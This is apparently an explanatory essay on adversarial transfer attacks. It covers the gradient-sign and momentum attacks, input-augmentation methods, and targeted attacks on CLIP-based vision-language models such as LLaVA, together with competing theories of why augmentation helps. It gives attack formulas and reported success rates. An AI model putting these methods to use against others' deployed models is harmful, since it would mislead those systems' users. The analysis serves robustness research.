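# Why input augmentation improves adversarial transfer, and whether the explanation holds for multimodal encoders

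## Adversarial images, surrogate models and multimodal encoders

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misread it. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that models with different designs, trained on different data, often misread the same altered picture. An attacker can therefore compute the alteration on a model whose inner workings they can access, then use it against another model that they can't inspect. The alteration's success on the second model is called transfer.

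Transfer succeeds more often when the attack randomly resizes, shifts, crops or mixes the image while computing the alteration. This is called input augmentation, which is distinct from augmenting training data, and researchers disagree about why it helps. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* that most of the research concerns image classifiers. Many vision-language systems instead process images with an encoder trained on captions, and an explanation that fits classifiers may not fit these encoders.

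### The perturbation and how an attack computes it

The clean image $x$ is a list of pixel values, and the perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes to them. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, which is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Experiments on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, often set $\epsilon$ to about 16 on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness.

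Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why small changes to an input can have a large effect, using a linear model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so if $\epsilon$ and $m$ are both 0.01, the sum grows by about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.04. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same method to work.

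The attack that follows from this is the fast gradient sign method. Let $\ell(x, y)$ be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss fastest. The attack keeps only the signs and takes one full-sized step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)).$$

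An iterated version takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each new point. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of past gradients, the momentum term $g$:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

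Dividing by the norm stops steps with large gradients from dominating the running sum. The factor $\mu$ sets how fast old gradients fade (at $\mu = 1$ they add up without fading). The clip keeps each pixel's change within the limit.

Repeating the gradient step without momentum makes the attack stronger on the model that supplies the gradients but weaker on other models. Dong and colleagues made adversarial images on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and also tested them on another, Inception v4. A single step fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Ten steps without momentum fooled Inception v3 on 100% but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. Adding momentum to the ten steps kept the 100% and raised the Inception v4 rate to 48.8%. It also made successive updates point in more similar directions. Most later work builds on the momentum attack, so when a study measures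 the effect of input augmentation, its baseline often already includes momentum's improvement to transfer.

### Surrogates, target models and what counts as success

The model that supplies the gradients is the surrogate. The model on which the finished image is tested is the target model, and in the strict setting the attacker has none of its parameters or gradients and may not even send it queries. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, use exactly this setting. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, chosen beforehand, which is harder. ("Targeted" refers to the chosen answer and has nothing to do with the target model.)

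The attack success rate is the share of test images for which the attack achieves its goal on the target model, but papers differ in which images they count. Dong and colleagues use only images that the models classify correctly. The fooling rate in the survey by Gu and colleagues excludes images that failed to fool the surrogate. Jiang and Chen report some results over all images and others over a correctly classified subset, and warn that the choice shifts the rate by whole percentage points. Rates are therefore safer to compare within one paper than across papers.

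### When a surrogate's gradient is useful elsewhere

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out a first-order account of transfer, one that treats the loss as a straight slope around the clean image. Call the target model's gradient $g$ and the surrogate's $\hat g$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the target model's loss by roughly

$$\Delta \ell \approx \delta^\top g .$$

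The attacker cannot see $g$ and picks $\delta$ to suit $\hat g$. If the limit is on the ordinary Euclidean length of $\delta$, the best choice for the surrogate is a step of length $\epsilon$ along $\hat g$, and the target model's loss then rises by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos(\hat g, g) \;\le\; \epsilon\, \|g\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is what an attacker with full access to the target model would achieve. The cosine, called gradient alignment, is the fraction of this that a transferred attack achieves. The other factor, $\|g\|_2$, is a property of the target model alone, so some models are easier to attack whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

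Under the per-pixel limit, the perturbation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, so each pixel where the two gradients agree in sign adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the target model's loss, and each pixel where they disagree subtracts the same amount. If all entries of $g$ have the same size and the signs agree on 55% of pixels, the transferred attack has a tenth of the effect it would have if every sign matched. At 50% agreement it has no effect. The full effect is so large in an image with 150,000 inputs that a tenth of it can be enough, so the same adversarial image may work on both models even when their gradients agree only weakly.

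Demontis and colleagues tested this explanation on several tasks. In one, distinguishing handwritten eights from nines, they trained surrogates and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images. Across their experiments, attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the target model's. The models were small by current standards; the neural networks in the digit task had two hidden layers of 50 units each. The derivation also assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the distance $\epsilon$, but in a deep network it may curve considerably. An iterated attack also computes gradients at a series of new points, where the two models' gradients may not align even if they do at the clean image. The formula is useful for identifying which factors affect transfer, but it predicts success rates poorly.

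Demontis and colleagues named one more factor, the variance of the surrogate's loss across retrainings on fresh data. The debate over augmentation involves a different variance, that of a fixed surrogate's gradient under random transformations or small input noise.

### Contrastive encoders, patches and connectors

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A contrastive encoder turns an image into a vector, its embedding, and has no list. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that write into the same vector space. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs, scales the embeddings to length one, and computes all $N \times N$ inner products, which for vectors of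 length one are cosine similarities. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $v_j$ for that of caption $j$, and a learned temperature $\tau$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i^\top v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i^\top v_j/\tau)} .$$

A corresponding term trains the model to identify the image that belongs to each caption, and training minimises the average of the two terms. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones. Their only augmentation of the training images was a random square crop. CLIP therefore learned to match a caption to many different crops of its image, which is relevant to attacks that also use random crops.

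Some CLIP image encoders are convolutional networks and others are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts the image into a fixed grid of square patches. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels has $N = HW/P^2$ patches, each $P$ pixels wide. The network maps each patch to a vector by one linear projection and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. Attention layers then combine information across all patches. One extra vector, the class token, gathers a summary of the whole image.

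When an image shifts sideways, a convolutional network's response shifts with it but otherwise stays much the same, because every layer is designed to work this way. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a vision transformer has far less of this built in and must learn spatial relations from data. Its patch grid is fixed, so shifting the image by half a patch changes the content of every patch. This is a reason to expect a small random resize or shift to disturb a vision transformer's gradients differently from a convolutional network's.

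To make a vision-language model, developers attach such an encoder to a language model through a connector. In LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connector is a single trained matrix $W$. It converts the encoder's patch vectors $Z$ into vectors $H = WZ$ of the same width as the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them alongside the user's text. Other models use more elaborate connectors built on attention. LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and used a CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches on images 336 pixels wide, which gives 24 patches a side, or 576 in all (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), each patch enters the connector as 1,024 numbers and leaves as 5,120.

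Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's CLIP encoder frozen throughout training, so an attacker who makes an adversarial image on the same public encoder lacks access only to LLaVA's connector and language model. This is an easier test than transfer to an unseen encoder, though papers may report both as transfer. Large vision-language models typically rely on similar image encoders, according to *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), so this overlap is common.

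### Two attack losses

Against a classifier, the attack usually raises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A contrastive encoder on its own outputs no such probability. The attack works instead on the cosine similarity between the perturbed image's embedding and some reference embedding $r$:

$$c(\delta) = \frac{f(x+\delta)^\top r}{\|f(x+\delta)\|\,\|r\|} .$$

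A targeted attack raises $c$, with $r$ taken from the content the attacker wants the model to see, while an untargeted attack lowers $c$, with $r$ taken from the true content. Both can use the same optimiser. The attack in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, lowers the similarity between a joint image-and-question embedding and the embedding of the answer, using the same repeated sign steps and clipping.

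The reference can be text or another image. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried both in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They chose a target sentence and matched the perturbed image either to the sentence's embedding or to that of a picture generated from the sentence. On one CLIP surrogate, average similarity to the sentence was 0.142 for unrelated clean photographs and 0.313 for the generated pictures. Perturbed photographs reached 0.302 when matched to the picture and 0.570 when matched to the sentence. The 0.570 score is far higher than that of actual illustrations of the sentence, which suggests that the attack exploited something particular to the encoder that other encoders may not share. More recent attacks mix the two kinds of reference; *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) combines a text term, an image term and a local term in one loss.

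The first-order account still applies if $c$ replaces $\ell$. However, while ImageNet classifiers share a list of labels, so that raising the loss on *y* means the same thing for the surrogate and the target, two encoders may not share coordinates or even the number of dimensions. The attack therefore transfers only if the pixel changes that move the image towards $r$ in the surrogate's embedding space also move it towards the target's own embedding of the reference.

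Success is also harder to define. Zhao and colleagues count an untargeted attack on a vision-language model as successful if it produces a wrong caption or answer, and they judge a targeted attack by how closely the output text matches the chosen response. Because texts can match to different degrees, the targeted success rate depends on the threshold the evaluator sets.

### The puzzle

To first order, the best direction for attacking a surrogate is the sign of its own gradient. Input augmentation replaces that gradient with one taken on a randomly transformed copy of the image. As expected, the attack becomes slightly less effective on the surrogate, but it surprisingly becomes more effective on models that were not used to create it. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) randomly resized and padded the image during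 an attack on six surrogates at once. Success on the surrogates fell from 96.6% to 88.9%, while success on a seventh, unseen network rose from 43.7% to 69.9%. With a single surrogate, the fall in surrogate success nearly vanished.

Under the first-order account, the transformed gradients must on the whole align more closely with the target model's gradient than the plain gradient does. But the transformations contain no information about the target model, so they can only change what the attack takes from the surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) raises a similar concern about multimodal encoders, arguing that an update with strong surrogate-specific components can defeat the surrogate and still be unstable on other models.

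There are four explanations for why augmentation improves transfer. It may keep the attack from overfitting the surrogate, or steer it into a region where the loss is flat, so that small differences between models matter less. It may also average out noise in the gradient, or favour features that many models have learned in common. Any of these explanations must account for a result from Jiang and Chen. On ImageNet, they found that random resizing and padding helped attacks made on standard surrogates but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points when the surrogate was robust, meaning trained on adversarial examples.

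## What augmentation does to the attack's gradient

A plain attack raises the surrogate's loss on a single image. An augmented attack raises the surrogate's average loss over many altered copies of that image. Let $T$ be a random transformation, such as a shift by a random number of pixels, and let $\ell(x)$ be the surrogate's loss on image $x$ with the label held fixed. The augmented attack looks for the perturbation that solves

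$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(T(x+\delta))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over all draws of $T$. Gu and colleagues use this expected loss as the common form of transfer attacks that optimise each image separately. It goes back to Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who had a different purpose. They wanted adversarial objects that would go on fooling one known classifier as the camera angle and lighting changed. The classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

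### The gradient of the expected loss

Write $z = x + \delta$ for the current perturbed image. By the chain rule, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$\bar g(z) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\,J_T(z)^\top\, \nabla \ell(T(z))\,\big].$$

$J_T$ is the Jacobian of the transformation, which gives how much each pixel of $T(z)$ changes when each pixel of $z$ changes. For each draw, the attack transforms the image, computes the surrogate's gradient at the transformed image, and multiplies that gradient by $J_T^\top$ to map it back to the original pixel grid. If $T$ shifts the image three pixels to the right, $J_T^\top$ shifts the gradient three pixels to the left.

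Augmentation can therefore change the point at which the attack computes the gradient, and it can change the gradient itself as it is backpropagated through the augmentation. The same holds for a contrastive encoder, with the cosine similarity $c$ in place of $\ell$. Some attacks on these encoders also crop the reference image at random, which makes $r$ random as well.

Augmentation changes the attack's gradient only because surrogates are not perfectly invariant to the transformation $T$. If the surrogate's loss were exactly the same on $T(z)$ as on $z$, for every image $z$ and every draw of $T$, the two losses would be the same function of $z$ and have the same gradient. A transformation that barely affects the loss may still redirect the attack, because two losses can have nearly equal values and quite different gradients.

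### The main families of transformation

Input Diversity (DI), the method of Xie and colleagues, resizes and pads the image with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They enlarge a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width below 330, then pad it with zeros at random positions to reach 330. Backpropagation discards the gradient on the padding and distributes the rest over the original pixels that the resize blended together. The mean gradient is the plain gradient weighted by $1-p$ plus the average transformed gradient weighted by $p$. Jiang and Chen mostly shrink the image instead, to no less than 90% of its width, and pad it back to its original size, so results for DI do not all concern the same transformation $T$.

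For translation, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, average over shifts of up to ten pixels in each direction. That could mean 441 gradients per step. To avoid the cost, they assume that the surrogate's gradient hardly changes when the image shifts a little. Only the reverse shifts then remain, and averaging them amounts to blurring the plain gradient with a fixed kernel $W$:

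$$\bar g(z) \approx W * \nabla \ell(z).$$

This assumption differs from translation invariance. If the loss were exactly invariant, the gradient would shift with the image, and reversing the shift would recover the original gradient without any blur. The kernel is easier to understand as a smoothing filter on the gradient than as a faithful average over shifted images.

In this literature, scaling usually means dividing the pixel values without changing the image's size. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) averages the gradients of five copies, $z/2^i$ for $i = 0$ to $4$. The Jacobian of each scaling is $1/2^i$ times the identity, so backpropagating through it multiplies the gradient by that factor without changing its direction. Any change of direction comes from computing the gradient at a different point. The same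 is true of *Admix* (2021), which adds a faint image $x'$ from another category before scaling, so that $T(z) = (z + \eta x')/2^i$. The usual strength is $\eta = 0.2$, and at $\eta = 0$ the method reduces to scaling.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, cut the image into four blocks, shuffle them and rotate each by up to 24 degrees. The transposed Jacobian maps each block's gradient back to the block's original position. Inception v3, the surrogate, still classified about 86.8% of the shuffled images correctly, so roughly one gradient in eight came from an image that it already misclassified. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) applies a different kind of transformation to each block, on the assumption that more varied copies improve transfer as long as they preserve the image's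 content.

Frequency-domain methods treat the image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. The best known is spectrum simulation, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes in a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random factor and converts the result back into pixels. Backpropagation then multiplies each pattern in the gradient by the same factor, so a pattern that the transformation suppresses in the image also counts for less in the attack.

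*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) tested 46 augmentations and found that simple colour changes, such as conversion to greyscale, performed about as well as the leading methods. Backpropagating through the greyscale conversion gives the gradient the same spatial pattern in the red, green and blue channels, so its signs agree across all three.

### The mean gradient and the scatter around it

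An attack cannot average over every possible transformation. It draws $m$ of them and averages those:

$$\hat g_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_{T_i}(z)^\top\, \nabla\ell(T_i(z)).$$

Let $g = \nabla\ell(z)$ be the plain gradient. If the draws are independent, the expected squared distance between $\hat g_m$ and $g$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_m - g\|^2 = \|\bar g - g\|^2 + \frac{V}{m}.$$

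The first part is the square of the gradient bias, the distance by which augmentation moves the mean gradient. This bias depends on the choice of $T$, and more draws do not reduce it. It helps transfer whenever it moves the mean closer to the target model's gradient. The second part is scatter, which equals $V$ divided by the number of draws. $V$ is the gradient variance over random transformations, meaning the average squared distance of a single draw from $\bar g$.

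These two effects are often conflated in the literature. For example, variance tuning is a widely used method that relies on a "gradient variance". In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues write this term as the mean gradient over nearby images minus the plain gradient, which is a vector that measures a change in the mean. The method adds this vector to the plain gradient, which gives the mean gradient over the nearby images.

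The shift in the mean can be large. Jiang and Chen averaged 20 draws of resize-and-pad on each of 15 ImageNet surrogates. The difference between the averaged gradient and the plain gradient was 0.59 to 1.23 times as long as the plain gradient. On a standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the averaged gradient was about half as long as the plain one and had a cosine of only 0.39 with it. To first order, a step along it keeps about two-fifths of the plain step's effect on the surrogate. That is still enough for the attack to succeed on the surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark, adding DI to the momentum attack lowered success on ResNet-50 itself only from 99.9% to 98.7%, and raised success on a vision transformer from 14.5% to 27.5%.

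### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a gradient has two components. Moving along the first, shared component also raises the target model's loss, while the second is specific to the surrogate. If the plain gradient is $(1, 2)$, its cosine similarity with the shared direction $(1, 0)$ is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$.

Suppose a random transformation leaves the shared component unchanged and flips the sign of the private component with probability 1/2. Each draw is either $(1, 2)$ or $(1, -2)$, so a single draw has an alignment of 0.45, no better than the plain gradient. But the mean over all transformations is $(1, 0)$, which is perfectly aligned.

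Averaging four independent draws covers part of the distance. The private component now has a typical (root-mean-square) size of $2/\sqrt4 = 1$, which gives an alignment of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1}} \approx 0.71.$$

With $m$ draws the formula is $1/\sqrt{1 + 4/m}$, which gives 0.91 for twenty draws. Jiang and Chen use this measure in their theory, and it divides by the root-mean-square length of the gradient. Averaging the cosine itself over the sixteen possible sign patterns of four draws gives 0.78, slightly higher than the formula's 0.71.

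If the private component keeps its sign under every transformation, each draw and their average are $(1, 2)$, and the alignment stays at 0.45 however many draws the attack takes. Averaging without any transformation also fails to improve alignment, because the gradients are all identical.

Real transformations probably fall somewhere between these cases. If the private component keeps its sign in three draws out of four, the mean is $(1, 1)$. Averaging four draws then gives a typical alignment of 0.60, and more draws can't raise it above 0.71. A transformation can also damage the shared component. If it always halves that component while flipping the private one at random, one draw has an alignment of 0.24, and averaging four only brings it back to the original 0.45.

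The example is simpler than an actual attack, where nobody can directly see which parts of the gradient are shared. It still shows that the gain depends on both the transformation and the number of draws.

### One draw per step

Many attacks sample only one random augmentation per step. Xie and colleagues note that their method, unlike that of Athalye and colleagues, does not estimate the expectation over augmentations within each step. In the two-dimensional example, a single sample gives no benefit, so the averaging has to happen outside the individual step.

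Momentum accumulates gradients across steps. At $\mu = 1$, where old gradients do not fade, the momentum term contains ten draws by the tenth step. If the underlying gradient stayed the same, the alignment in the example would reach 0.85 by then. The perturbation also accumulates the steps, so private movements in opposite directions partly cancel even without momentum.

The results of Xie and colleagues fit this account. They made adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. DI raised success from 14.8% to 35.5% without momentum and from 36.6% to 63.9% with it. DI therefore helps even without momentum, although the gain in percentage points was larger with it. The comparison with independent draws is only approximate, since the image changes between steps and the early steps are based on very few draws.

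Other attacks average within each step before they update the momentum. Wang and colleagues average over 20 block-shuffled copies per step, and say they do so to remove the variance that the random transformation introduces. In such methods, averaging partly removes variance that the augmentation itself created. This variance differs from the noise already in the surrogate's gradient, which shows up when small random noise is added to the image. Jiang and Chen separate the two in their model, where $V$ has one part from the transformation's randomness and another from the surrogate's noise passing through the transformation. Averaging reduces both parts, but augmentation can improve on the unaugmented gradient only by reducing the second.

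Some augmentations involve no random draw, so they isolate the effect of changing the mean. The five scaled copies of Lin and colleagues are the same at every step, so $V$ is zero. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, scaling raised the momentum attack's average success rate from 38.3% to 47.9% over thirteen models (the ResNet-50 surrogate, seven other networks and five defences), so changing the mean can evidently improve transfer without random sampling. The translation kernel is also fixed, and its change to the mean can evidently help against some targets and hurt against others. Its average was only 38.8%, but success on Swin, a vision transformer, fell from 28.1% to 19.0%, while success against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, rose from 13.3% to 32.3%.

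There is also evidence that the number of draws matters. DI averaged 49.6% in the benchmark, while a variant that averages several resized and padded copies per step reached 68.1%. The variant also varies the amount of resizing, so the extra draws may not account for the whole gain. Comparisons between families have the same problem. In their block-shuffling experiments, Wang and colleagues ran scaling with 5 copies per step, Admix with 15 and their own method with 20. The benchmark averages rise in the same order, from 47.9% to 56.6% to 74.0%. Either better transformations or more averaging could explain that ranking. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) therefore compares methods at an equal number of copies. Changing only $m$ while holding $T$ fixed isolates the effect of averaging better still, because it changes the scatter at each step but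 not the mean gradient at any given image.

### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations are compatible with the expected-loss formula, so telling them apart requires measurements. The formula can also be read in more than one way. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, treats the surrogate together with a transformation as a new, neighbouring model, so an augmented attack on one model becomes an attack on many. The algebra is the same whether $T$ is treated as part of the image or the model.

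| Explanation | What augmentation changes | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less overfitting | The perturbation depends less on details of the surrogate | The gap between the attack's success on the surrogate and on unseen models, as the steps accumulate | Augmentation helps just as much where the plain attack shows no such gap |
| Flatter loss regions | The finished image lies where the surrogate's loss changes little nearby | The change in the surrogate's ordinary loss within a fixed distance of the finished image | Flatter images transfer no better, or equally flat images transfer at very different rates |
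| Lower gradient variance | The gradient behind each step scatters less around its mean | Scatter and transfer as the number of draws rises, with $T$ fixed | Transfer does not improve as scatter falls, or augmentation helps just as much where there was little noise to remove |
| Shared features | The mean gradient turns towards directions that raise the loss on many models | Gradient alignment with unseen models, using enough draws to make scatter negligible | Transfer improves while alignment does not |

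The predictions overlap, most clearly for flatness and variance. Take a loss in one dimension that rises steadily with a ripple on top, $\ell(z) = z + a\sin(kz)$, and let the augmentation add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(z+\xi)] = z + a\,e^{-k^2s^2/2}\sin(kz).$$

At $ks = 2$ the ripple shrinks to about 14% of its former height. Its slope and curvature shrink by the same factor, so the averaged loss is flatter and its gradient varies less from point to point. Yun and colleagues argue more generally that augmentation can smooth a surrogate's gradients. Finding smoother gradients during the attack therefore supports both explanations equally. The flatness explanation also requires evidence that the surrogate's unaveraged loss is flat around the finished image.

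The variance and shared-feature explanations also overlap. In the two-dimensional example, all the scatter lies along the private axis, so removing it necessarily favours the shared direction. The two effects differ when a private component survives every transformation, because the gradient can then vary little between draws but still align poorly with the gradients of other models. If the attack used only a few draws, a rise in alignment is weak evidence for shared features, since less scatter would also produce it. A better test is to average the augmented gradient over many draws and measure whether it or the plain gradient lies closer to the gradients of models that the attack never used.

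## The overfitting explanation

A model overfits when it learns details of its training data that do not hold for new data. Dong and colleagues applied the term to attacks. They argued that one large step "underfits" the surrogate, because the loss is not linear over that distance, while many small steps "overfit" it by climbing to a poor local maximum of its loss. They proposed momentum as a solution. Xie and colleagues accepted this explanation and proposed input augmentation as another solution.

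### The analogy with training

Xie and colleagues start from the view that repeated steps overfit the surrogate. They note that augmenting training images helps keep networks from overfitting. They also cite evidence that simple transformations often make adversarial images harmless, and infer that transformed copies are hard cases that give the attack more useful information. They conclude that transforming the image at random during the attack should improve transfer.

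This argument works only if attacking a model resembles training one. Lin and colleagues later explained the resemblance: the perturbation corresponds to the trained weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the unseen target models to the test data. In these terms, an attack on one 299 × 299 colour image fits about 268,000 adjustable numbers to a single training example, the surrogate, so overfitting would be unsurprising.

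The mapping also exposes a gap in the argument. Augmentation in training changes the data, which corresponds to the surrogate, but input augmentation changes the image. It is not obvious that resizing an image amounts to using a new surrogate.

### Raising the transformation probability

Xie and colleagues varied the probability $p$ of transforming the image from 0 to 1, in attacks on six networks at once. As $p$ rose, success on the six surrogates (white-box success) fell and success on a seventh, unseen network rose. Even a small $p$ improved transfer considerably and cost little on the surrogates. At $p = 1$ the attack never uses the untransformed image, and there they found the best transfer. They plotted these curves without printing the values, but their tables give the results for $p = 0$ and $p = 0.5$. Averaged over all seven choices of the unseen network, they are:

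| Attack | $p$ | Success on the six surrogates | Success on the unseen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 0 | 96.7% | 25.1% |
| Without momentum | 0.5 | 90.9% | 50.8% |
| With momentum | 0 | 96.8% | 46.0% |
| With momentum | 0.5 | 92.1% | 63.1% |

A good regulariser does the same in training: the fit to the training data gets a little worse and test accuracy improves. However, transfer can improve without any visible loss of fit, as it did when Xie and colleagues attacked Inception v3 alone. They also note that more steps or smaller ones would win back some of the lost success on the six surrogates. The trade-off may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to fool six networks in a limited number of steps. (A success rate near 100% can also hide a fall in the surrogate's loss, which would be the better measure of fit.)

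### One surrogate as many models

Lin and colleagues closed the gap in the analogy by counting the transformation as part of the model. They call a transformation loss-preserving if

$$\ell(T(x)) \approx \ell(x) \quad \text{for every image } x,$$

with the label held fixed. Transforming the image before the surrogate $f$ processes it then gives a new model, $f'(x) = f(T(x))$, which is about as accurate as $f$. They call this model augmentation. Five scaled copies of an image amount to five models, so the attack has an ensemble of surrogates without anyone training more networks.

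Real ensembles do improve transfer, and results from Xie and colleagues allow a rough comparison with DI. Plain attacks on single standard networks fooled Inception v3 on 21% to 22% of images, and a plain attack on six networks together fooled it on 43.7%. Attacks on single networks with DI fooled it on 43% to 54%. One surrogate with DI therefore did about as well as six without it, or better, although three of the six were robust models and may have been poor surrogates.

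If augmentation only imitated an ensemble, it should help less when the attack already uses a real one. Without momentum, however, DI raised the success rate of the six-network attack by 26 percentage points, the same as its average gain for the single-network attacks. With momentum, the gain was 9 points for the six-network attack and averaged 23 for the single-network attacks, but the six-network attack already succeeded on 71.4% of images without DI, so it had less room to improve.

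How well the loss-preserving condition holds depends on the transformation. For scaling, Lin and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 clean ImageNet images, multiplying the pixel values by factors from 0.1 to 2.0. The average loss barely changed between 0.1 and 1.3. This is decent support for the condition, but the faintest copy in their attack uses a factor of 1/16, below the tested range, and a stable average doesn't show that the loss is stable on every image. They assumed the condition holds for small shifts, which is plausible for convolutional networks but less so for vision transformers, whose patch grid is fixed. A heavy crop can remove the labelled object, which should sharply raise a classifier's loss on that label.

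A transformation can violate the condition and still work well. Block shuffling causes some misclassifications, but it outperformed scaling in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, although it used more copies per step.

The condition also conflicts with Xie and colleagues' premise that simple transformations make adversarial images harmless. Such transformations would change the loss on those images a great deal, so they cannot preserve the loss on every image. The two claims are compatible only if the condition is limited to clean images. The useful transformations would then be those that preserve the surrogate's loss on clean images but disrupt a perturbation fitted too closely to the surrogate. This seems the most sensible version of the idea, but Lin and colleagues measured the loss only on clean images, so their experiment doesn't support the claim about perturbations.

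Guo and colleagues treat transformed copies of the surrogate as its neighbours and argue that the target models lie in the same neighbourhood. They measure the distance between two models as the difference in their average loss, so two equally accurate classifiers are at distance zero even if their gradients are unrelated. The target models fall within the surrogate's neighbourhood simply because they are all accurate, and this does not guarantee that transformed copies of the surrogate share the target models' weaknesses.

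### Overfitting as a measurable gap

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give the analogy an exact form. They treat trained networks as random draws from a population. Let $\ell_\theta(z)$ be the loss of the network with weights $\theta$ on the adversarial image $z$. The attack raises the average loss $L_N$ of its $N$ surrogates, but transfer depends on the expected loss $L_P$ over the population:

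$$L_N(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_{\theta_i}(z), \qquad L_P(z) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\ell_\theta(z)].$$

Overfitting is then the gap $L_N(z) - L_P(z)$. A small gap is not enough for transfer, since a clean image has hardly any gap and fools almost no one. Yao and colleagues therefore ask how far $z$ falls short of $z^*$, the most transferable image within the perturbation limit. The shortfall splits into three parts:

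$$L_P(z^*) - L_P(z) = [L_P(z^*) - L_N(z^*)] + [L_N(z^*) - L_N(z)] + [L_N(z) - L_P(z)].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because the attack produces the $z$ that maximizes $L_N$. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the largest difference between $L_N$ and $L_P$ on any image.

Their main theorem bounds the shortfall by the sum of a complexity term and a dependence term. The complexity term measures how flexibly the surrogates' losses can vary from image to image, and its upper bound is lower for networks with smaller weights. The dependence term grows when the surrogates' weights depend on one another. Both terms shrink as the number of surrogates, $N$, grows, so the theorem supports using many surrogates that are diverse and, where overfitting is a problem, simple. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on three standard datasets of small images and used up to 18 of them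 in one attack. Adding surrogates consistently raised the attack's success rate against a separate, larger network.

The theorem gives the direction of each factor's effect but cannot be used to predict a success rate. If the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, the shortfall cannot exceed $\beta$. Yet at 95% confidence, the dependence term alone exceeds $\beta$ for attacks with 91 or fewer surrogates, even fully independent ones.

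The theorem does not apply to transformed copies of one model. It requires that any event with zero probability under independent draws also has zero probability under the actual draws. Transformed copies all share the same weights, which has zero probability under independent draws from a continuous population, so the requirement fails and the theorem gives no bound.

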